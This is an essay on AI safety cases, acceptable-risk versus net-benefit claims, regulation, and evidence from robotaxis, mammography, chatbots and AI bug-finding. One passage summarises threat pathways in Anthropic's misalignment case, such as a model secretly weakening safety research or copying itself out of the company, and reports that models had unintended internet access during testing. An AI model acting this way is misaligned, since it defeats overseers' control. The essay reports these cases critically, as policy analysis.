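AI companies borrowed the safety case from industries in which someone other than the operator decides what is safe enough. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, British law required the operator of every offshore platform to submit a safety case to a regulator.

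The standard that operators have to meet, "as low as reasonably practicable", goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The side of a mine road had collapsed and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

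Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets upper and lower limits for this rule. It generally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for the public. Below 1 in a million, it seldom asks for more precautions. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

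Suppose that having a nurse review the symptom chatbot's doubtful conversations costs $500,000 per million uses and saves 5 healthy years, each worth $50,000. The review costs $250,000 more than the health it saves is worth, so it lowers the chatbot's net value. But if a cost becomes grossly disproportionate only at three times the benefit, which here is $750,000, the maker must add the review anyway. The rule deliberately favours safety over net value, and it doesn't take the chatbot's own benefits into account.

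Leaving out the benefits did little harm in a safety case for an oil platform. The Health and Safety Executive describes a tolerable risk as one that people live with to secure certain benefits, and the government had already decided that the country wanted oil, so a safety case could take the benefits as given. Nobody outside the company has made such a decision about a new AI model.

Safety cases can fail even at the job they were designed for. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

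Feakins and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues published related criticisms of AI safety cases in 2026. Anthropic's August report provides an example of the problem of unforeseen risks. Its section on misalignment resembles a safety case and contains eight numbered claims, including that the models lack strong abilities to act covertly, that any widespread and severe misalignment would probably have been discovered, and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

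thezvi disputes the last of these. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model secretly weakening safety research or copying itself out of the company, and argues that each is unlikely. But showing that one can handle eight dangers chosen in advance says little about a ninth. The section also excludes honest mistakes and careless code, although in thezvi's view the harm in the Hugging Face episode was mostly incidental. And Anthropic had failed to notice that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, which weakens an argument that relies on noticing misbehaviour.

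Anthropic currently both writes the argument and decides whether it is convincing. An outside regulator could require the company to add a pathway or lower its limit.

### European law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must reduce these risks as far as technically feasible through design, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be acceptable, so checking hazards one at a time is not enough.

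The article sets no limit and does not ask for evidence of benefit. High-risk systems include those that sort emergency patients, so the article could well apply to the symptom chatbot. If the chatbot also counts as a medical device, medical device law separately requires its maker to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. A high-risk system for screening job applicants would face no such test. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

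Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider how likely and how large a use's benefits are when deciding whether to add it to the high-risk list. Developers of systems on the list then have to show only that the risk is acceptable.

Separate rules and a voluntary Code of Practice cover the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused to. Commitment 4 of the code's safety and security chapter is the most explicit acceptable-risk requirement in any of these documents. For each systemic risk, a company must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

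The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Describing those conditions is useful because the regulator learns what to watch for after release. But the company chooses its own tiers, and it can meet the whole commitment without mentioning a benefit.

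### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk of catastrophe and use those assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their published framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They face a fine of up to $1 million for a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

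SB 53 sets no limit on risk. A developer with a lax framework complies if it publishes the framework and follows it. But the law makes it costlier for a company to claim that a model is safe when its own tests show otherwise.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to change it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach, replacing the prohibition and its test of acceptable risk with a duty to disclose.

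The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

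An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company does what it says it does. Such an audit would be valuable, given how long Anthropic's classifiers were off without anyone noticing. Any claim that a safeguard reduces harm depends on the safeguard running, and an audit would provide evidence of that. Auditors could assess whether the risk is acceptable only if the standards included a risk limit, and could assess net benefit only if the standards covered benefits.

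### Rules for federal agencies

The clearest net-benefit test in American AI policy applied to the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Before using such a system, an agency had to describe its expected benefit with measures such as lower costs, shorter waiting times or less risk to life. If the agency could not quantify the benefit, it had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It then had to compare the benefits with the risks, and the memo told agencies not to use a system unless the benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the risks.

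For a veterans' hospital that wanted the symptom chatbot, this would have meant estimating how many patients would get faster care and how many emergencies the chatbot would miss. If the hospital could not quantify the gain, it would also have had to consider alternatives such as hiring more nurses. A positive case needs to answer these questions, and the hospital could do so because it knew the task, the patients and the existing service. The developer of a general-purpose model often lacks this knowledge.

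The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which is meant to speed up the government's use of AI. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must still test the system in advance, state its expected benefit and assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, and an official must accept the remaining risk. But the new memo drops the instruction not to use AI whose benefits don't outweigh its risks, so an agency may collect almost all the information needed for a net-benefit judgement without making one.

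The requirements compare as follows:

| Document | What someone must show | Claim required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Acceptable risk, with no stated limit | OpenAI's leaders |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1) | The risk is acceptable once a model reaches a critical capability level | Acceptable risk | Google DeepMind |
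| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4) | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it | Net benefit, with no required estimate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard and overall | Acceptable risk | The provider, subject to regulators |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 4 | Each systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Acceptable risk, by the company's own criteria | The company, which reports to the AI Office |
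| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes a framework and follows it | None of the three | The developer; the state can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | None of the three | The developer; the state can sue |
| White House accord (2026) | The company has a safety team, an outside auditor and internal controls | None of the three so far | The companies and their auditors |
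| Memo M-24-10 (2024, since replaced) | The benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks | Net benefit | The federal agency |
| Memo M-25-21 (2025) | The expected benefit, the likely effects and an official's acceptance of the risk | Acceptable risk | The federal agency |

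## What evidence could show that an AI system does more good than harm?

To show that an AI system does more good than harm, researchers have to find out what happened to the people it affected and estimate what would have happened to them without it. They have come close for driverless taxis and for software that helps doctors read mammograms. For chatbots, they have run a few trials that tracked mood and well-being over several weeks. For AI models that find security flaws, they have counts of flaws and official warnings about attacks, but nobody can yet combine these into an estimate of net benefit.

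### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes the most detailed comparison. By June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its taxis had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

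The counts include every crash, whoever was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, so the benefit extends to people who never chose to ride in a Waymo. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a driverless car can do little about a human driver behind it who fails to stop. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169.

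The comparison was not randomized, so the result depends on how fairly Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Waymo must report even minor crashes, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference 74%, which is still large. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the rate of those crashes was also 82% lower. It adjusts for where its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

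The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the rate was 68% lower. This varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

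This is an independent check of the method but not of the data, since the institute also relied on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that Waymo volunteers. Its researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and the driverless result is based on only 64 such crashes. Other companies do not disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The institute concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

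Insurance claims provide another check, because they do not depend on police reports. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer brakes and airbags therefore explain little of the difference.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo compares itself with the average driver, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That is a sensible baseline for estimating how road safety changes when Waymo replaces ordinary driving. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, and their rides add traffic. At the rates above, injury crashes would increase if less than about 18% of Waymo's miles replaced miles driven by people. For example, if Waymo drove 100 million miles and replaced only 10 million human ones,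 injury crashes would rise from about 38 to 67, even if the added miles were a tiny share of a city's total traffic. Waymo therefore overstates the margin when it argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths, and at the national rate of slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over this distance. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped. The results combine many versions of the software, so they describe the fleet's past performance better than they predict how it will perform after the next update.

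Crash rates also leave out problems that do not involve a collision. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions with dead traffic lights and made traffic jams worse. The robotaxis that blocked fire engines would not appear in the figures either, unless they were also in a collision. The figures also exclude the benefits of the rides, for example to blind people who cannot drive.

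Waymo's data are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets than the driving they replace. That covers the safety part of a net-benefit claim, and the rest is plausible because people choose to pay for the rides. The data do not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo also separates the two, describing fewer crashes as a safety benefit and judging whether a car is "safe enough" in a separate safety case before release.

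In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a driverless car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports repeated incidents in construction zones as well, though Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). At the end of the month, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

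The freeway pause and the recall are consistent with the good crash record. The pause limits the possible harm, because a car that drives into a closed lane at 65 miles an hour can kill several road workers. A recall limits how long one fault can keep causing crashes across a fleet. Waymo's figures cannot show whether the pause was worthwhile, because they include no freeway driving and the disaster it was meant to prevent has not happened. The pause may also cause some ordinary crashes if passengers take the freeway with a human driver instead.

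### AI-supported breast screening

Breast screening has better evidence because researchers could assign women at random. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with AI-supported reading in almost 106,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how software sorted the scans by risk, after which one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. The software also helped the radiologists decide what looked suspicious.

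In an early analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the whole trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, and had 44% fewer scans to read with AI.

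Some cancers would never have caused trouble, so finding more of them is not necessarily good. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which women discover after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and tend to be aggressive. Some grew quickly after the scan, some were invisible on it, and radiologists missed others.

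Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group, and its rate was 12% lower. The uncertainty was wide, from 35% lower to 18% higher. But the researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was at most slightly worse, and the result met the limit they had set in advance of 20% more interval cancers.

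The trial's sensitivity figure needs more care. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, where "the cancers" means those found at screening plus the interval cancers:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

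With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but the number that appeared before the next round (interval cancers) fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Most of the other 65 would have appeared later or not at all. Sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% even if there had still been 93 interval cancers and none of the 76 extra cancers would ever have harmed anyone.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That may be right, since cancer is easier to treat at that stage. But slow-growing cancers that need no treatment can look the same, and 23 of the 76 extra cancers were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules where they began. Later screening rounds should help settle this. If the AI group then has fewer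 cancers than the other group, radiologists found many of the extra ones early.

MASAI supports the claim that the risk of missed cancers is acceptable, judged against a limit the researchers set beforehand. It also gives good but incomplete support to a claim of net benefit, because AI-supported reading kept missed cancers within that limit and freed much of the radiologists' time. Its main weakness is that it did not measure deaths or show how many women had unnecessary treatment. It also tested only one product in one country's screening programme, and it compared screening with AI to screening without AI, so it cannot show whether screening itself does more good than harm.

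Even a good trial becomes less informative when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%. A developer who reported only the first result could describe the update as a clear improvement, although it was no better at flagging the cancers that screening had missed.

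### Fewer bad answers from a chatbot

In October 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or heavy emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that ChatGPT gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour than it did before the change.

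The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in test conversations, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39–52% fewer problems with GPT-5 than with the older GPT-4o. A change this large probably reflects a real improvement, even though clinicians don't always agree on what a good answer is.

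The chatbot's answers improved, but OpenAI did not report what happened to the people who received them. A suicidal user may ignore a good answer or phone a friend despite a poor one. To support a claim of reduced harm, the figures would have to show that fewer people hurt themselves or went without treatment. OpenAI's later refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra also did not measure what happened to users.

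The figures are even weaker evidence about users' overall health, because most of ChatGPT's effect on health probably comes from answers that break no rule. Someone who talks to it for three hours every night may get only kind and sensible replies but still sleep less and see fewer friends. Another user may be less lonely, or may finally make an appointment with a doctor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad answers reduced users' health by 10 units a month and the change cut that loss to 3. Even with this 70% fall in harm from bad answers, the net effect could be +47 units a month if ordinary use adds 50, or −53 if it takes away 50.

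### Trials of chatbots

Researchers can measure the net effect by giving some people a chatbot and others something else. In March 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in *NEJM AI*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale for those using the chatbot and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list.

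That is direct evidence of benefit over waiting, which is a realistic baseline for people who cannot get a therapist. It does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Participants also rated their own symptoms knowing whether they had the chatbot, which can exaggerate the effect. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human supervision, which most people who confide in a chatbot do not have.

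Trials of general-purpose chatbots have been less encouraging. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly varying whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who used it more were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more because they were already lonely. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of use but not show whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it.

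Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute came closer to testing net benefit in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025). They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about lighter subjects. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, and about three quarters of those who received it said they had followed it. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than the control group's.

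In that trial, people acted on safe answers but had no lasting gain in well-being, so a score for safe answers cannot show that well-being improved. But a single conversation is limited exposure, and some advice, such as to see a doctor about a mole, can be valuable without making anyone happier within three weeks.

In a longer trial with more than 3,500 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its user. After a month, people were more attached to the more relationship-seeking versions, but the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A company that used attachment or time spent as a sign of benefit would have wrongly concluded that these versions did users more good.

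None of these trials was large enough to measure effects on suicide, which is rare even among people in distress. A chatbot could improve the average user's mood and still contribute to a few deaths. To find out, researchers would need to link records from millions of users to hospital and death records while protecting users' privacy.

### Flaws found by Project Glasswing

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can find security flaws before attackers do. The benefit could be very large, because many organisations use the same software and one repair can protect all of them. But after a flaw is found, several more steps have to happen before anyone is protected.

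Anthropic publishes counts for the part of the work that covers open-source software, whose code anybody can read. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired in the software | 629 |

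About one in eight reported flaws had been repaired. A repair protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic warns that many may not have. A company that cites the number of flaws its model has found as a benefit, as Anthropic does in its *Public Benefit Report*, is using the figure at the top of this table, which includes flaws that have not been repaired.

VulnCheck, a security firm that sells data on such flaws, is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in that time. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic's own figure is 629. VulnCheck counts entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether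 or not they replied to the report.

The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Even that may be too low, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without announcing how they found them. But it may also include repairs that would have happened without Anthropic. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

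Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. The roughly 1,650 duplicates therefore don't support VulnCheck's further claim that other people are finding the same flaws first.

Its criticism of the burden on maintainers is stronger. Many of them are volunteers, and each report takes time to check. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of real flaws applies only to the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers do not intend to repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic sent about 3,200 reports to maintainers without outside review, partly because projects had asked for them. Anthropic's *Launching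 an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot check the findings as fast as the models produce them.

### Attacks that cannot yet be subtracted

Attackers were also using AI over the same months. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said they were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, at lower cost and on a larger scale. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the October breaches are thought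 to involve AI, though nobody has established how many.

Weighing the 629 repairs against the rise in attacks would compare the benefits of one thing with the harms of another. Glasswing uses Anthropic's restricted models. The attacks in the British warning used open models and resold access, so most of them would probably have happened even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. They belong in an estimate of AI's overall effect on security, but only some of them, if any, belong in an estimate of Glasswing's effect.

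The repairs and the attacks may also involve different flaws. Glasswing looks for unknown flaws, while the attackers mostly used old ones that organisations had failed to repair. A company that has not installed last year's updates gains little when a model finds a new flaw and the maintainer releases another update.

The value of a repair also depends on whether anyone would have exploited the flaw. If attackers would have exploited 1 in 1,000 flaws, the 629 repairs would have prevented less than one case of exploitation. At 1 in 20, they would have prevented about 31. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have repaired them in time. The low count fits both explanations, which have opposite implications for Glasswing's value.

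The records of attacks are incomplete too, because some victims never notice a breach and others keep it quiet. The date of an assessment also matters. At the start of November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. The agency warned of a rise in attacks three weeks later. The balance of good and harm on either date could look quite different a year later, once more repairs are in place or attackers have better models.

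Glasswing could still produce much better evidence. Anthropic cannot check every project at once, so it could choose at random which willing projects to scan first. After a year, researchers could compare the early and late groups by the number of flaws that attackers exploited and the hours that maintainers spent on reports. Exploitation is rare, so the trial would need many projects. It would also miss attackers who gave up on a well-defended project and went after another. But it would at least include a comparison group, which the present counts lack.

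### What makes net benefit measurable

The evidence differs most in what it compares:

| Deployment | Comparison | Main result | Main weakness | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Average human drivers in the same cities | 82% fewer injury crashes per mile | Excludes freeways and harms other than crashes | Net benefit, for injuries on city streets |
| AI-supported mammography | Two radiologists without AI, at random | No more than 18% more interval cancers, and 44% fewer scans to read | No data on deaths or unnecessary treatment | Acceptable risk for missed cancers, and probable net benefit |
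| ChatGPT's October 2025 update | ChatGPT before the update | 65–80% fewer undesired responses | No data on users' health | Harm reduction, if the responses were causing harm |
| Therabot | A waiting list, at random | A larger fall in depression over four weeks | Small, short and supervised by staff | Net benefit over waiting, in the short term |
| Project Glasswing | None | 629 flaws repaired | Unknown how many would have been exploited | Harm reduction is plausible but unmeasured |

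Waymo and MASAI have the strongest evidence partly because each system does one job. Researchers can count what goes wrong per mile driven or per mammogram, both for the AI and for the people it replaces. ChatGPT has no such unit, so its developer would have to study one use at a time, such as asking about symptoms or talking about depression.

The comparison group has to represent a real alternative. Random assignment is best because it balances differences that nobody thought to measure, but Waymo's case shows that careful observation can be convincing when the effect is large and the data on human drivers are good. Comparing a system with its earlier version is easiest for a company, which already has both, but this cannot establish net benefit.

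Outcomes are harder to collect than model scores, mainly because serious harms are rare. Suppose 200 emergencies per million enquiries go unrecognised under a health service's current arrangements, and the symptom chatbot would reduce this to 150. A randomised trial would need about 1.1 million enquiries in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could measure how long people with chest pain take to reach hospital, which is closer to what matters than the chatbot's score on a medical exam. But doctors would first need evidence that this delay predicts deaths, or the trial could repeat the mistake health authorities made with tar readings.

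A trial also has to count people who never use the system. Waymo's figures include pedestrians and cyclists, because police record everyone hurt in a crash. A trial that followed only the users of a cyber-capable model would miss both the victims of attacks and the maintainers who spend time checking false reports. Randomly assigning users would not help much, because the harm falls on people outside both the treatment and control groups. A developer could instead release a system in some regions before others and compare, for example, the number of frauds that residents report. This would work for harms that stay close to the user, such as a chatbot's effect on a local clinic, but it would work badly for cyberattacks, since an attacker in one region can choose a victim in any other.

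## How should companies and regulators keep the two claims apart?

Good evidence of net benefit can cost more than the product itself, and most products go on sale without any. A software company, for example, doesn't have to prove that its new spelling checker does more good than harm. Whether an AI developer should have to prove net benefit depends mainly on who suffers the harm, who decides on the release and whether anyone can undo the damage.

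### The case for requiring proof of benefit

People may accept a risk for themselves that others have no right to impose on them. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has at least chosen to ask, but the victim of a fraud that a criminal planned with the same model made no such choice. A limit on risk gives that victim some protection. But any limit above zero leaves some danger, and exposing strangers to even a small danger is hard to justify if nobody gains from it. Radiation law forbids tiny but pointless doses for the same reason. This argument supports adding a benefit test while keeping the limit, since a stranger could object to a grave risk however much the users gained.

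Developers also profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a release brings society 50 units of benefit and 60 of harm. If the developer earns 10 of the benefit and pays for 5 of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, it gains 5, although society as a whole loses 10.

The same gap can make a developer too cautious. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, argues that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with users rather than developers. A developer that earned only 4 of the 50 units of benefit, and expected to pay for 5 of the 30 units of harm, would hold back a release with a net benefit of 20. So the profit motive is a reason to distrust a developer's own verdict, but it doesn't necessarily lead developers to release too much. They are most likely to do so when victims cannot find or sue the company, as with most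 cybercrime.

Refunds, lawsuits and recalls can correct many mistakes after a sale, but they cannot reverse a death or retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Proof in advance matters most in those two cases. A developer that can detect a fault and withdraw its system within a day has a stronger case for releasing it and learning from the results.

The case is therefore strong for a downloadable model that could help attackers harm strangers but weak for a tool that summarises its user's own meetings.

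### Objections to a requirement

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against requiring approval of models before release, argues that nobody can add up the benefits of a general-purpose model because it has countless uses. The AI Now Institute (2024), which generally favours stricter regulation of technology companies, partly agrees. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for a specific application, where someone can check whether it is safe and effective, and may be unworkable for the underlying model.

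The objection is weaker against narrower questions. For example, if vetted security firms already have access to a model's hacking abilities, a regulator can ask the developer what the public would gain from having access too.

Another objection is that buyers already judge benefits. A company that keeps paying for a coding assistant presumably finds it useful, and officials are unlikely to know better. This reasoning works when buyers can see the benefit and also bear the harm. It failed for light cigarettes because buyers could not tell how much tar they were inhaling. Sales figures also leave out harm to people other than the buyer, such as fraud victims.

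From 1938, American law required manufacturers to show only that a new drug was safe, leaving doctors and patients to judge whether it worked. Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this requirement had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them better on average. Other researchers attributed part of the decline to other causes. A benefit test can itself do harm, and its supporters have to count that harm.

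Much of that harm comes from delay. Critics of an FDA for AI point out that the agency approved propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, three years after it became available in Europe, and cite estimates that delays to such drugs cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed when a drug they approved kills someone, but rarely when a patient dies waiting. The critics also contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. Discovery and trials take up most of those years, so the comparison exaggerates the regulator's share, but even a six-month review would use up about half of a model's useful life.

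Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad release would do. Suppose a good model does 10 units of net good a month, a bad one does 200 units of net harm before anyone stops it, and a three-month review catches every bad model. The review is worth having if the chance of a bad model is above about 13%. If the developer could stop a bad model after only 20 units of harm, the chance would have to be above 60%. Delay is therefore a strong objection to reviewing systems that are easy to withdraw, but a weaker one when the damage would be large and permanent.

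The most serious objection is that developers could use inflated benefits to excuse grave risks. A company might say that its next model will help cure cancer, and nobody could prove otherwise. If only expected values were compared, a promised benefit of 1,200 units would justify a 1% chance of losing 100,000, because the expected loss is 1,000. The remedy is to apply the limit on risk first and not let the developer's claimed benefits raise it. If the benefit test can then only block a release, exaggerating the benefits can't win approval for a model that the risk limit alone would rule out.

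### An FDA for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes a detailed case for borrowing the FDA's methods. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that the models behind products such as ChatGPT are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk medical devices, and more novel. It recommended requiring developers to get approval before putting such a model on the market, and a second approval for uses in high-risk areas. Developers would bear the burden of proof, and the regulator could demand their data.

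The institute acknowledged that high compliance costs could favour large companies, that the FDA mostly assesses products with a narrow purpose, and that a regulator short of expertise might rely too heavily on the industry. It wanted funding at least comparable to that of bodies such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had more than 1,000 staff and £140 million a year.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They described approval regulation as a licence that depends on required experiments. They argued that it fits advanced AI poorly because the product is hard to define, many companies contribute to each system, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms. They suggested that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better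 tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but it too sets out groundwork for governments to do first.

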